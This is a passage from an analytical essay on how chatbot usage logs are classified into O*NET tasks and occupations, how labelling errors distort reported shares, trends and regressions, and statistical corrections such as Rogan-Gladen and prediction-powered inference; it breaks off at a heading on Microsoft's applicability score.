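Chin and Richmond suggest that AI may be broadening people's jobs, but they acknowledge that their data can't show how the same people would have divided their work without it. Designers may have been making flyers, and marketers talking to customers, before they had chatbots. If AI does let people stand in for missing specialists, cross-occupation messages should be more common in small workplaces. The data modestly support this. Among users who sent a typical number of messages, cross-occupation messages made up 18.9% of work messages in workspaces with two to five seats and 16.3% in those with more than 100. But the share did not fall steadily with workspace size among the heaviest users, and a large company may buy only a few seats.

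Employers' records can also supply job titles. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) linked job titles to use of ChatGPT Enterprise, a version that organisations buy and manage centrally. They studied 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations, six months after each adopted ChatGPT Enterprise. For 973 of these, they could also classify messages by task.

Researchers found that early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones, and that people in marketing and communications sent more than executives did. A table of message counts therefore gives extra weight to the work of junior staff. Executive tasks could be rare in an organisation's statistics even if all its executives use AI.

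The job titles have their own weaknesses. The researchers had to sort them into broad classes, which can introduce the same kinds of error as coding survey answers. Some users had no usable title, and the researchers saw each title at only one point in time, so someone who had been promoted might be in the wrong group. Even a correct title doesn't prove that a message was for work, because people can use a work account to ask about their own lease.

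### Sessions, hours and people

A survey can cover people's whole working day, including the parts that never reach a chatbot. Several studies of scientists published in 2026 have combined usage data with surveys or other estimates. For Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), the company analysed about 207,000 research sessions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports the results for Claude's chat and office tools and for Claude Code, its coding agent, alongside Anthropic's estimates of how researchers spend their time:

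| Task | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions | Researchers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 33.7% | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| Data gathering | 11.5% | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 4.2% | 2.1% | 7.1% |

These gaps don't show that the labels are wrong. Researchers have no reason to use AI for each task in proportion to the time it takes, and gathering data often involves physical work that a chatbot can't do. The amount of work in a session also varies. One data-analysis session might save a researcher five minutes and another a week.

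The low figure for ideas is harder to interpret. Anthropic suggests that people may rarely use Claude for this because some scientists prefer to develop their own ideas or think AI is bad at it. But it also suggests that people may come up with ideas during sessions labelled as something else. If a researcher has Claude analyse some data and then discusses what might explain the result, labelling the session as data analysis leaves the discussion uncounted.

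The mix of tasks also depends on the product. In a separate sample from Claude Science, a newer Anthropic product, work on ideas and hypotheses made up 8% of sessions. That is slightly more than the estimated share of time researchers spend on such work, while the share in ordinary Claude sessions is well below that estimate.

A task can be important even if it makes up a small share of conversations. Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, who ranked ideas and hypotheses as most important to research results. Most respondents were active AI users in the life and health sciences, so scientists in general might rank them differently.

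OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) started with people instead of sessions, analysing over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. According to OpenAI's summary page for the study, 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas.

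The 68% may seem to contradict Anthropic's 4.2%, but one is a share of people and the other a share of sessions. Suppose that every session has a 4.2% chance of being about ideas, whatever the person's other sessions are about. Among people with 26 sessions each, the fraction with at least one session about ideas would be:

$$1 - (1 - 0.042)^{26} \approx 0.67$$

Both figures could be true of the same group of scientists, because developing ideas can be common among them and still account for few of their sessions.

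In *AI in Science*, Google's researchers Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined 15 million Gemini interactions with a survey of more than 600 scientists and devised a new taxonomy of scientific tasks. They found that scientists use language models for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts. Reading and writing are more prominent in OpenAI's results, and data analysis is more prominent in Anthropic's, but this may be due to the taxonomies rather than a difference between the chatbots' users. For example, extracting figures from a published paper could count as reading in one taxonomy and data gathering in another.

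Surveys aren't a perfect standard either. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues note that people may misremember or misreport how they use AI, and usually give less detail than logs do. If a survey and logs cover the same people, a difference between them is less likely to come from comparing different kinds of people. Anthropic combined a survey, interviews and Claude Code data from its own staff, though staff at an AI company aren't typical workers. The engineers and researchers said they used Claude most often to fix errors in code and to learn about the company's codebase.

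### What happens after the conversation

Whether AI assists or replaces paid work depends partly on what people do with its answers. Handa and colleagues classified 43% of conversations as automation, in which Claude carries out a task with little involvement from the user, and 57% as augmentation, in which the user learns something, refines a result or has their own work checked. They warn that augmentation may be more common, because people can edit Claude's answers outside the chat window. One person might send an email exactly as Claude wrote it while another rewrites half of it, and the two transcripts could be identical.

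Anthropic built a tool in which Claude conducts interviews, and used it to ask 1,250 professionals how they use Claude's answers. Their descriptions can be compared with the classifier's split between augmentation and automation, but a difference would not necessarily mean that either was wrong, because people tend to describe their usual way of working, whereas the classifier counts conversations. For example, someone who thinks of Claude as a collaborator on large projects may also delegate dozens of small tasks to it each week. This person might describe mostly augmentation in an interview, even though most of their conversations would count as automation. Some people may also understate how much they delegate, to avoid seeming replaceable.

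Even an accurate account of what someone did with an answer doesn't show what would have happened without AI. To estimate that, researchers need a comparison group or a record of what changed. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence of this kind. Controlled trials found that AI raised productivity by 20% to 60%, and field experiments found gains of 15% to 30%. In online freelance markets, demand for easily replaced skills such as writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%. American companies that adopted AI reduced their hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13%. The review discusses chatbot conversations separately, as an emerging source for future research.

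Usage data can't replace these studies, as evidence from Denmark shows. Handa and colleagues cite a survey from late 2023 in which half of the workers in the Danish occupations most exposed to AI had used ChatGPT. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that the economic effects in Denmark were still smaller than 1%. AI use can therefore be widespread in an occupation with almost no measurable change in its pay or employment, at least in the first few years.

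### Who is missing from the records

A chatbot company's logs contain nothing about people who don't use its products. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists conducted in February and March. Of these, 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents, which write and run analysis code by themselves. Twice as many researchers with typically male names used these agents as those with typically female names, and researchers at top universities were 40% more likely to use them. Agent logs would therefore give a distorted picture of social science, even if every conversation were labeled correctly.

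Business data have similar gaps. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues found that American public companies that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and more valuable than non-adopters and invested more in research. They also note that non-adopters may use another company's AI, and their employees may use ChatGPT on personal accounts. A company or industry may therefore have a low figure only because its AI use is recorded elsewhere.

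What a product can do also affects who uses it. Claude's consumer chatbot produced only text when Handa and colleagues collected their data, so they expected it to attract fewer people who need images or video, such as fashion designers. In many countries, people may use AI mainly through WhatsApp or a search engine. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that the donated ChatGPT histories they collected leave out this use.

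Researchers outside the AI companies find it hard to fill these gaps. According to Anthropic, they can rely on the companies' published analyses, which often address questions the companies chose, or use public datasets, which skew towards casual use. However, one public dataset, WildChat, skews towards technical users. In a pilot programme, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude data with the tool formerly called Clio. This gives outsiders more choice over the questions, but the data still cover only Claude users.

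### Uses that O*NET doesn't describe

O*NET describes paid jobs in the United States, but people around the world use chatbots, often for unpaid tasks. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that personal use made up between 55% and 64% of conversations in each of the four countries they studied. They argue that much of it is household production, the economic term for goods and services that people produce for their own household. A classifier limited to O*NET has to leave this use out or assign it to an occupation.

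OpenAI's 24 topics obscured some of the most common local uses. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's clusters, health and wellness was the largest topic in Brazil (9.2%) and India (8.0%), and Urdu-English translation was the largest in Pakistan (7.2%). Advice on earning money online made up nearly 6% in both India and Pakistan, and conversations about emotions and self-reflection made up 5.5% in Brazil.

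O*NET would label some of these conversations more specifically than OpenAI's topics do, but the labels could be misleading. A conversation in which someone describes their symptoms to decide whether to see a doctor might count towards medical work. Translation requests could count towards protective services, as they did in the index that Somerstep and colleagues built from WildChat. The topic shares also depend on who took part. Recruiting through a crowdsourcing site probably made advice on earning money online more common than it would be among other users.

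Emotional conversations are difficult to classify because people usually want practical help too. For each country, one author read 100 conversations that the classifier had labelled as expressing something, and found very few without a request. In one, a person in Nigeria described paying an online seller a large sum and then hearing nothing, and asked what to do. A classifier might reasonably label this as a legal task, which would describe the request fairly well but make a private person's distress look like AI doing legal work.

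O*NET can also become outdated. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that a static list can't capture new tasks and occupations that AI creates. Existing jobs change too. Chin and Richmond cite research by Atalay and colleagues, who found that a substantial part of the long-run change in American work happened within job titles. If marketing becomes a normal part of designers' jobs, researchers using an old list will still count it as another occupation's work.

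Long agent sessions are also hard to classify with the list because one session can include several kinds of work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that, in a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. If the shop owner asks an agent to rebuild the online shop, the agent might write code, compare payment services, rewrite the product descriptions and draft a returns policy in one session. If that session gets only one label, it will probably be programming, and the statistics will omit the legal and marketing work. The owner's part in the session is closer to management than to any of these tasks.

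### Replacing the list or keeping it

Cai and colleagues propose a reorganised version of O*NET. They split its task statements into single activities and arranged these in a tree under 1,113 broader activities. For example, "Write report" and "Write email" both come under "Write". An activity can have more than one parent. Transferring information comes under both thinking and interacting, so a classifier doesn't have to choose between them.

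This structure could solve some problems with task statements. A classifier could label the shop owner's request as repairing code without implying that the owner had replaced a faulty component. If a conversation is vague, the classifier could stop at a broad activity, as human coders do when they assign only the first digits of an occupation code.

But Cai and colleagues used the tree to classify descriptions of 13,275 AI applications and data on 20.8 million robots, not conversations. People usually write a description of an application to explain what it does, whereas a user may never state the purpose of a conversation. The tree also takes its specific activities from O*NET, so although it separates tasks that O*NET bundles together, it has no specific label for anything O*NET never included. Religious questions and self-reflection might end up under a broad heading such as "Converse".

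Clustering conversations without a list avoids this limitation, but the results are harder to compare. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella divided each country's conversations into 500 small clusters, then merged them into 50 topics for India and 36 for Brazil, choosing where to stop partly by eye. With fewer topics, each one tends to be larger, so Brazil's higher figure for health and wellness may partly reflect how much they merged. If a company repeated this process every year, readers couldn't easily tell whether people were asking more health questions or the health topic had become broader.

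That is a good reason to keep a fixed standard. O*NET also lets researchers connect AI use with official data on wages and employment, and with earlier studies of technology and work. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used OpenAI's topics to compare their results with the company's. They recommend that companies publish both fixed categories and topics found separately in each country.

Results based on a shared list of categories are comparable only if companies apply the list in the same way. Microsoft and Anthropic both use O*NET, but their shares differ partly because Microsoft spreads a conversation over several activities, while Anthropic assigned it to a single task. Even a category that is applied consistently over time may not suit every purpose. If the legal category always includes tenants and customer-service staff, its trend may be a useful guide to demand for legal help, but not to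 how lawyers use AI.

A company that changes its categories could keep its results comparable with earlier ones by labeling the same sample of conversations with both the old and new lists and publishing both sets of shares. Readers could then see how much of a shift came from the new categories and how much from changes in how people used AI.

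## How labelling errors distort shares, trends and correlations

Researchers have found that the classifiers often choose labels that people wouldn't. How much this distorts a published percentage depends on how far the mistakes cancel out. If a classifier wrongly adds as many conversations to a category as it wrongly leaves out, the share is right even though many of the labels are wrong. If it wrongly adds more than it leaves out, the share is too high, and classifying more conversations doesn't correct it.

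### From the true share to the observed one

Suppose a dashboard reports the share of conversations about programming. Write $\theta$ for the true share, $r$ for the classifier's recall and $s$ for its specificity. The classifier finds a fraction $r$ of the programming conversations and wrongly adds a fraction $1-s$ of all the others, so the observed share is:

$$p = \theta r + (1-\theta)(1-s)$$

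Suppose 10% of conversations are about programming, and the classifier has a recall of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 for that category. Out of 1,000 conversations, it correctly labels 85 of the 100 programming ones and wrongly labels 45 of the other 900 as programming. The reported share is therefore 130 out of 1,000, or 13.0%.

The classifier is wrong about only one in 20 of the other conversations, but there are nine times as many of them. Shares of uncommon categories therefore tend to come out too high. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel at a true share of 25%, and above that the observed share is too low. In general, they cancel at a true share of $(1-s)/(2-r-s)$, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They study language models that grade other models' answers, which poses the same statistical problem.

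A larger sample narrows the confidence interval but does not correct the labelling error. With a million conversations, the usual 95% confidence interval around 13.0% runs from 12.93% to 13.07%, which excludes the true 10%. In simulations with 1,000 graded answers, Lee and colleagues found that such intervals almost never contained the true share, except when it took one of a few values.

### Working backwards

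If the recall and specificity are known, we can solve the equation for the true share:

$$\theta = \frac{p-(1-s)}{r+s-1} = \frac{0.13-0.05}{0.80} = 0.10$$

This is the *Rogan-Gladen estimator* (1978), which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The numerator subtracts the share of conversations that the classifier would label as programming if none were. The denominator, Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that applies the label equally often to programming and to everything else, in which case the formula is undefined.

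Dividing by $J$ magnifies any error in the numerator, by a factor of 1.25 when $J$ is 0.8 and by a factor of five when $J$ is 0.2. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting $J$ before trusting any corrected figure and, when $J$ is low, treating every estimate with more caution instead of looking for a better formula.

Some of the error comes from estimating recall and specificity from a limited number of human labels. Suppose people label 200 random conversations, of which 20 are about programming. Even if the classifier then labels an unlimited number of conversations, the corrected share of 10% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Counting 20 out of 200 without the classifier gives almost the same margin. Lee and colleagues found a similar result on a benchmark of chatbot answers, where none of the seven models they tried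 as graders was accurate enough for this correction to beat human labels alone.

The formula can also give a negative share, when the classifier assigns fewer conversations to a category than its estimated error rate predicts. This can easily happen for very rare categories. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, sets negative results to zero.

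With many categories, a confusion matrix replaces the two error rates. Let $C_{jk}$ be the probability that a conversation truly in category $k$ gets label $j$, and collect the observed and true shares in lists $\mathbf{p}$ and $\boldsymbol{\theta}$. Then:

$$\mathbf{p} = C\boldsymbol{\theta}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\theta} = C^{-1}\mathbf{p}$$

*Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier* (2018) uses this inversion to estimate the sizes of social groups, and warns that even good classifiers give biased shares, particularly for small groups. The method assumes that the matrix is known exactly and that the members of each category look the same in the labelled data as in the population.

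Inversion works badly for categories that the classifier can hardly tell apart. Take O\*NET's near-duplicate tasks for network problems and debugging, and suppose that the classifier gets each right 55% of the time and otherwise picks the other. If it puts 50% of these conversations under debugging, the corrected share is also 50%. If it puts 52% there, the corrected share is 70%:

$$\frac{0.52-0.45}{0.55-0.45} = 0.70$$

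An error of two percentage points in the observed share becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected share. Broad groups are easier to correct because the classifier confuses them less often, but correcting them still takes many human labels. For Anthropic's 12 top-level headings, there are 132 separate error rates to estimate, and its researchers checked 150 conversations.

### Trends that shrink, vanish or reverse

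An error that stays the same might seem harmless to anyone who only wants to follow a trend. It does less damage there, but doesn't cancel completely. If recall and specificity are constant, the observed change between two periods is:

$$p_2-p_1 = (r+s-1)(\theta_2-\theta_1)$$

With the error rates above, a real rise in programming's share from 10% to 15% appears on the dashboard as a rise from 13% to 17%. The direction is right, but the measured increase is four percentage points instead of five, and the relative growth is 31% instead of 50%.

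Now suppose the true share stays at 10% and the company switches to a better classifier, with the same recall but a specificity of 0.98 instead of 0.95. The observed share falls from 13.0% to 10.3%:

$$0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.90 \times 0.02 = 0.103$$

A reader would conclude that programming had lost a fifth of its share, although its true share had not changed. If the true share had instead risen to 12%, the dashboard would show a fall from 13.0% to 12.0%. In both cases the new figure is more accurate than the old one, but comparing the two is misleading.

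A three-percentage-point gain in specificity is small for a new model, but the break it causes here is at least as large as many published trends. Larger changes can also have more than one explanation. The five-point fall in the share of Claude's ten most common tasks may mean that people were using Claude for more varied things, but a classifier that spread similar conversations over more of O\*NET's near-duplicate tasks would produce the same fall. Readers therefore need to know whether the same model and instructions labelled both samples. Anthropic's June report introduced a new output classifier, which doesn't affect the older task shares, and a new sampling method, which can.

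Changes in the conversations can also change error rates, even if the classifier stays the same. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 during the week that its March report covers. If a new model writes longer answers or asks more questions, a classifier that reads the whole transcript receives different input, even if people ask for the same things.

### Did expressive use of ChatGPT really grow?

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report one of the largest trends in this literature. In the ChatGPT histories they collected from four countries, the share of conversations labelled "Expressing" rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth in about three years. Their blind check, with a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.78, makes it possible to correct the final figure:

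$$\theta = \frac{p \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall}} = \frac{0.20 \times 0.35}{0.78} \approx 0.09$$

Out of every 100 conversations, the classifier labels 20 as expressing, and seven of those labels are correct. Those seven are 78% of the truly expressive conversations, so the true total is about nine.

This estimate treats the single annotator's judgement as correct and applies error rates from a sample of the whole collection to its last months. The sample was also small. The rounded percentages would fit, for instance, 40 conversations labelled as expressing, of which 14 were labelled correctly. In that case, precision could be anywhere from about 22% to 50%, and the true share from about 6% to 13%, which is still well below a fifth.

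It's harder to say whether the share of expressive conversations actually rose. If 13 of the 20 labels are wrong and 91 of the 100 conversations aren't expressive, the classifier labels about 14% of the non-expressive conversations as expressive. At that rate, the observed share would have been at least 14% even in a month with no expressive conversations. It began at a few percent, so the classifier must have made this mistake much less often in the early conversations than in the later ones.

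Suppose the observed share began at 3%. At most three labels per 100 conversations were correct at the start, compared with seven at the end. Correct labels therefore account for four to seven points of the 17-point rise, and wrong labels for the other ten to 13. If the classifier's recall was 0.78 throughout, the true share rose from below 4% to about 9%. So expressive use probably grew, but by much less than the observed share did. But if recall was only a third in the early conversations, the true share could have been 9% all along.

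The study's strongest evidence is that the same people's expressing share rose by 13.7 points between their first and last three active months (95% interval 12.0 to 15.3). The interval accounts for chance in which users took part, but not for labelling errors. If recall and specificity are assumed constant, correcting for these errors increases the rise to 21.5 points, which makes no sense because it is more than double the final level of 9%. The corrected rise is only about six points if precision and recall are assumed constant instead.

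Wrong labels may have become more common because people told ChatGPT more about themselves when asking for practical help. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that users learned that context improves the answers, or that newer models led them to share more. In either case, disclosure would have grown much more than conversations whose main purpose is to express something. A blind check of a few hundred conversations each from the start and the end of the period could show how much of the rise is real. The researchers have released the labels but not the conversations, though academics can apply to see some of them.

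### Differences between groups

Economists often use labels in a regression, for example to test whether programming conversations take longer than others or whether some countries use AI more for school. Labelling errors affect the results differently depending on whether the errors are related to the other variables in the regression.

Suppose programming conversations last ten minutes longer on average than others, and the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to length. With the error rates from the start of this section, about 35% of the conversations labelled as programming are about something else, and about 2% of the rest are about programming. Because each labelled group contains some conversations that belong in the other, their average lengths differ by only 6.4 minutes. More data would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to ten. When the label is the outcome,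 as in a comparison of programming's share in two countries, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by $J$, which is 80% here.

In a regression with many categories, each category's estimated effect becomes a weighted average of the effects for everything that the classifier puts there. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) derives this through the confusion matrix. If category $k$ has $n_k$ members with a true effect $\beta_k$, the expected estimate for category $j$ is approximately:

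$$\tilde\beta_j \approx \frac{\sum_k C_{jk}\, n_k \beta_k}{\sum_k C_{jk}\, n_k}$$

Suppose AI saves 60 minutes in each of 1,000 software conversations and 20 minutes in each of 100 accounting ones. The classifier mistakes 10% of the software conversations for accounting and 20% of the accounting ones for software. The accounting category then contains 80 accounting conversations and 100 software ones, and its estimated average saving is 42 minutes, more than twice the true figure. The estimate for software barely changes, from 60 to 59. Misclassification distorts estimates most for small categories that get confused with large ones, because even a small fraction of the large category can outnumber the correctly classified conversations in the small one.

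Labelling errors that vary with other variables in the analysis can create a false difference or reverse a real one. In a simulation of such errors in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), the uncorrected estimate had the wrong sign. Only two of the four corrections tested worked, and both used the outcome variable to predict which labels were wrong.

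Labelling error rates can differ between languages, which distorts comparisons between countries. Suppose schooling makes up 30% of conversations in two countries that speak different languages. If the classifier's recall is 0.85 in both, but its specificity is 0.95 in one and 0.85 in the other, the observed shares are 29% and 36%. A researcher might look for an economic explanation of this gap, although labelling errors produced it.

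Labelling errors that differ between countries could distort one of the main findings about AI use around the world. Daepp and Slaughter found that schooling was a more common use of Microsoft's chatbot in poorer countries (a rank correlation of −0.64 with national income per person) and leisure a more common use in richer ones (0.69). They instructed the classifier to count "formal or structured questions as might appear on a school assignment" as schooling. People writing in a second language may phrase ordinary questions more formally, and the study also found that users in Asia and Africa relied on English more than their populations' knowledge of it would suggest. The classifier could therefore mislabel ordinary questions as schooling more often in poorer countries.

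There is no direct evidence that differences in labelling errors produced this pattern, and differences in income may well explain most of it. But the blind check reported agreement only for all countries combined, and it included 16 users from low-income countries and 13 from high-income ones, too few to compare error rates between the two groups. The correlations are statistically significant, but a significance test can't separate real differences in use from differences in labelling errors.

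### Measuring the errors with an audit sample

None of these problems requires a perfect classifier to solve. Researchers can have people label a random *audit sample*, estimate the classifier's errors from it, and correct the published figure. The 2026 guidance by Dell and Rambachan, written for a National Bureau of Economic Research lecture on AI-generated data, recommends this wherever it is possible. For a dashboard, the steps would be:

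1. Write a definition that settles borderline cases, such as whether an apology to customers about a broken website counts as programming.
2. Draw a random sample from the same conversations that the published share describes. Every conversation needs a known chance of selection above zero. Hard or rare cases can have a higher chance, but choosing only conversations that contain certain keywords leaves out the cases where the classifier may err differently.
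3. Have trained people label the sample by the written definition in a blind check.
4. Use the differences between the two sets of labels to correct the share, and report a margin of error that includes the uncertainty from the audit.

The audit must measure error rates in the same unit that the dashboard reports. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of how well a language model detects faults in customer-service agents, could give only a rough correction because it had measured recall for types of fault but needed it for single turns of a conversation. Likewise, error rates for whole conversations can't properly correct a share of messages.

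The simplest correction is *prediction-powered inference*. It adds the average difference between human and classifier labels in the audit to the classifier's share for all the conversations:

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\text{mean classifier label}}_{\text{all conversations}} + \underbrace{\text{mean (human label} - \text{classifier label)}}_{\text{audit sample}}$$

Suppose the classifier labels 13.0% of a million conversations as programming. In an audit of 1,000 of them, it labels 131 as programming and people label 102. The correction is −2.9 points, so the corrected share is 10.1%. Researchers can repeat this subtraction for each category without estimating a confusion matrix. Even a very bad classifier only widens the margin of error and does not bias the result.

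A refined version gives the classifier's labels less weight when they are noisy. With 200 audited conversations and the error rates used above, the approximate margins of error are:

| Method | Margin of error around 10% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±4.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.4 points |
| Refined version | ±2.9 points |

The million classified conversations thus make 200 human labels about as informative as 400. Dell and Rambachan say that a couple of hundred good labels are often enough for a reasonably accurate yes-or-no classifier. That many labels would be enough to show that programming isn't 30% of conversations. But a company would need a margin of one percentage point before reporting small changes, and even with the refined version, people would have to label about 1,700 conversations to reach it. The margins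 would be wider if a few heavy users supplied many of the conversations, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other.

*Design-based supervised learning*, developed by Egami and colleagues, extends the same idea to regressions. It replaces each classifier label with an adjusted value:

$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{Y}_i + \frac{A_i}{\pi_i}\left(Y_i - \hat{Y}_i\right)$$

Here $\hat{Y}_i$ is the classifier's label and $Y_i$ is the human label. $A_i$ is 1 if the conversation is in the audit and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is its chance of selection. If one conversation in 1,000 is audited, each mistake found represents about 1,000 in the full data. A single adjusted value can fall far outside the range 0 to 1 (−999 for a conversation that the classifier wrongly called programming), but the adjusted values are correct on average, so a regression with them as the outcome gives unbiased estimates.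 This holds even if the errors vary with language or country, provided that the audit covers every language and country.

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used language models to sort speakers at city council meetings into officials and members of the public. To check the results, people labelled 1,761 speakers by hand. The models found 77.7% of the public speakers and mistook 5.9% of the officials for members of the public. At these rates, an observed public share of 30% corresponds to a true share of about 34%. The audit was more than ten times the size of Anthropic's first check, even though it covered two categories instead of thousands.

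Correcting a share for labelling errors can only move it towards what the human labellers would have said. The paper on council meetings calls its measured accuracy of 87.7% a lower bound, because some of the apparent errors are the labellers' own mistakes. The figure is a lower bound only if the models don't repeat those mistakes. When two people agree with a kappa of about 0.51, as Microsoft's annotators did for work activities, the corrected share may depend a good deal on which of them does the audit. Auditing transcripts also can't correct a label that depends on facts outside them, such as the user's occupation.

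### Old audits and new traffic

Human labels are expensive, so companies may want to reuse one audit. Statistical offices have the same problem. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of using a program to count solar panels in aerial photographs, and compares two corrections. The first inverts the confusion matrix, as above. The second uses precision, the fraction of items given the label that belong in the category. It multiplies the observed share by precision, then adds the share of all items that belong in the category but didn't get the label.

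When the audit is a random sample of the current population, the precision method is more accurate than inverting the matrix. But precision depends on how common the category is, so the method becomes biased once the true share changes. Meertens and colleagues proved that this bias grows in proportion to the change and that a larger audit doesn't reduce it. Inverting the matrix avoids this bias as long as the classifier's error rates for each true category stay the same.

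Lee and colleagues found that prediction-powered inference has the same weakness when the audit and the new data have different true shares. The table shows what happens if a company audits its classifier when the true share of programming is 10% and reuses the audit after that share has doubled to 20%. In the last column, the company has also switched to the classifier with a specificity of 0.98.

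| Method, with the old audit | Same classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 21.0% | 18.6% |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 18.0% | 15.6% |
| Precision method | 15.1% | 13.6% |

Only the Rogan-Gladen correction gives the right answer when the classifier stays the same, and every correction makes the new classifier's figure less accurate. A company that changes its classifier therefore needs a new audit, even if the new classifier is better.

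### When nobody may read the conversations

Privacy rules often stop people from labelling a random sample of real traffic, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI checked their classifiers on user feedback and public conversations. Daepp and Slaughter came closer by using a random sample of Copilot users, but only the two of them were allowed to label the conversations. They have since deleted all the user data, which protects the users but also means that nobody can now test whether the errors vary with national income.

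Researchers can avoid the problem by using chat histories that people consent to donate, but those who agree may use chatbots differently from those who don't. Removing names and other details can also remove information that the classifier could have used.

The remaining option is to borrow error rates from public or donated conversations. Dell and Rambachan ask researchers who do this to state which of two assumptions they are making. Under *outcome stability*, a given label is equally likely to be correct in both sets of conversations, so precision carries over. Under *measurement stability*, conversations of a given type have the same chance of receiving each label in both sets, so recall and specificity carry over.

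Outcome stability is hard to defend for chatbot data. Suppose programming makes up 40% of conversations in a public dataset with many technical users, but 10% of a company's traffic. A classifier with a recall of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 on both would have a precision of 92% on the public data and 65% on the company's. Measurement stability is more plausible, but it fails if programming conversations are easier to recognise in the public data, or if other conversations there are less likely to be mistaken for programming.

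Error rates borrowed from other data can still help identify which conclusions are safe. If specificity on the real traffic is between 0.93 and 0.97, and recall is 0.85, an observed share of 13% implies a true share between 7.7% and 12.2%. That range is too wide to detect a trend of one or two percentage points. But the conclusion that computing's share of Claude conversations (37.2%) exceeds its share of American jobs (4%) is safe. For the true shares to be equal, the classifier would have to mislabel about 35% of non-computing conversations as computing, which is very unlikely given the results of the human checks.

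A classifier that misses none of the 20 true cases in a small borrowed sample may still have a recall well below 100%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a study of how to compare chatbots, therefore treats recall as uncertain even when the sample contains no misses. After the study corrected one difference between two versions of a chatbot for labelling error, the interval for that difference included zero. It did not use a separate set of 288 human labels to correct its results, because there was no evidence that the error rates would be the same.

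Using one set of borrowed rates to compare groups is even riskier. Fiedler tested this with language models that graded two other models' answers to biology questions. One grader had a $J$ of 0.38 for the first model's answers but only 0.09 for the second's. Correcting with shared error rates led one biology comparison to rank the two models in the wrong order with high confidence. In simulations with a similarly large gap in $J$, correcting with shared rates was worse than not correcting. A company that measured its error rates on English conversations and applied them to Hindi ones could make the same mistake.

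Companies can also run several classifiers on the private conversations without anyone reading them. If at least three classifiers make their mistakes independently, their pattern of agreement reveals each one's error rates and the true share, with no human labels. But this method would count a mistake that the classifiers share as a correct answer. Dell and Rambachan describe newer work by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer that allows for limited shared error and gives a range instead of a single figure. The limit has to come from other datasets where people know the right answers.

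When a company changes its classifier, it can run the old and new versions on the same conversations, as it can with a change of categories, without anyone having to read them. In the programming example, the old classifier would report 13.0% and the new one 10.3%, so readers would know that the 2.7-point drop came from the change of classifier. They still couldn't work out from those figures that the true share was 10%.

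## Occupation scores built on the labels

Economists who study jobs rarely use the published shares directly. They want one number per occupation to compare with its wages or employment, so they have to convert task and activity labels into occupation scores. This requires several choices unrelated to the classifier's accuracy, and some of them can completely change the results.

### From tasks to occupations

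Handa and colleagues divided a task's conversations equally among the occupations that list it. Suppose 900 conversations match a task that O\*NET lists for three occupations, which have 2 million, 100,000 and 5,000 workers. Each occupation gets 300 conversations. AI use per worker then appears 400 times as high in the smallest occupation as in the largest, though nothing in the conversations supports this. Dividing them by employment would instead assume, also without evidence, that workers in all three occupations use AI at the same rate.

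Activities that almost everybody performs cause a different problem. Most people with a desk job edit text, but O\*NET lists editing for only a few occupations. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, cite research by Bick and colleagues showing that more than 15% of OpenAI's chats were labeled as editing written materials or documents, but only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that include this task. When nurses and salespeople ask ChatGPT to polish their emails, those chats are therefore counted toward the few occupations that list editing. In a survey of workers, the most common 5% of tasks accounted for 19% of AI use, compared with 57% in the chat data.

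Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft don't divide conversations among occupations. They measure how Copilot does on each activity across all conversations, then weight the activities by their importance to each occupation. The weights come from O\*NET's surveys, in which workers rate a task's importance from 1 to 5 and say whether it is relevant to their job at all:

$$\text{task weight} = 2^{\text{importance}} \times \text{relevance}$$

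Each extra point of importance doubles a task's weight, so a task rated 5 counts 16 times as much as one rated 1. The researchers chose doubling because they think the five-point scale compresses very large differences. They add up the weights of the tasks under each activity and divide by the total weight of the occupation's tasks.

The scores for the AI's side leave out the weight of physical tasks, which a text chatbot can't perform. GPT-5 was used to label which of 18,796 tasks were physical. The labels held up well when two people checked 200 of the tasks. One person agreed with GPT-5 on 183 and the other on 184, and the two agreed with each other on 181.

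### Microsoft's applicability score

The *AI applicability score* of occupation $i$ adds up its activities $j$:

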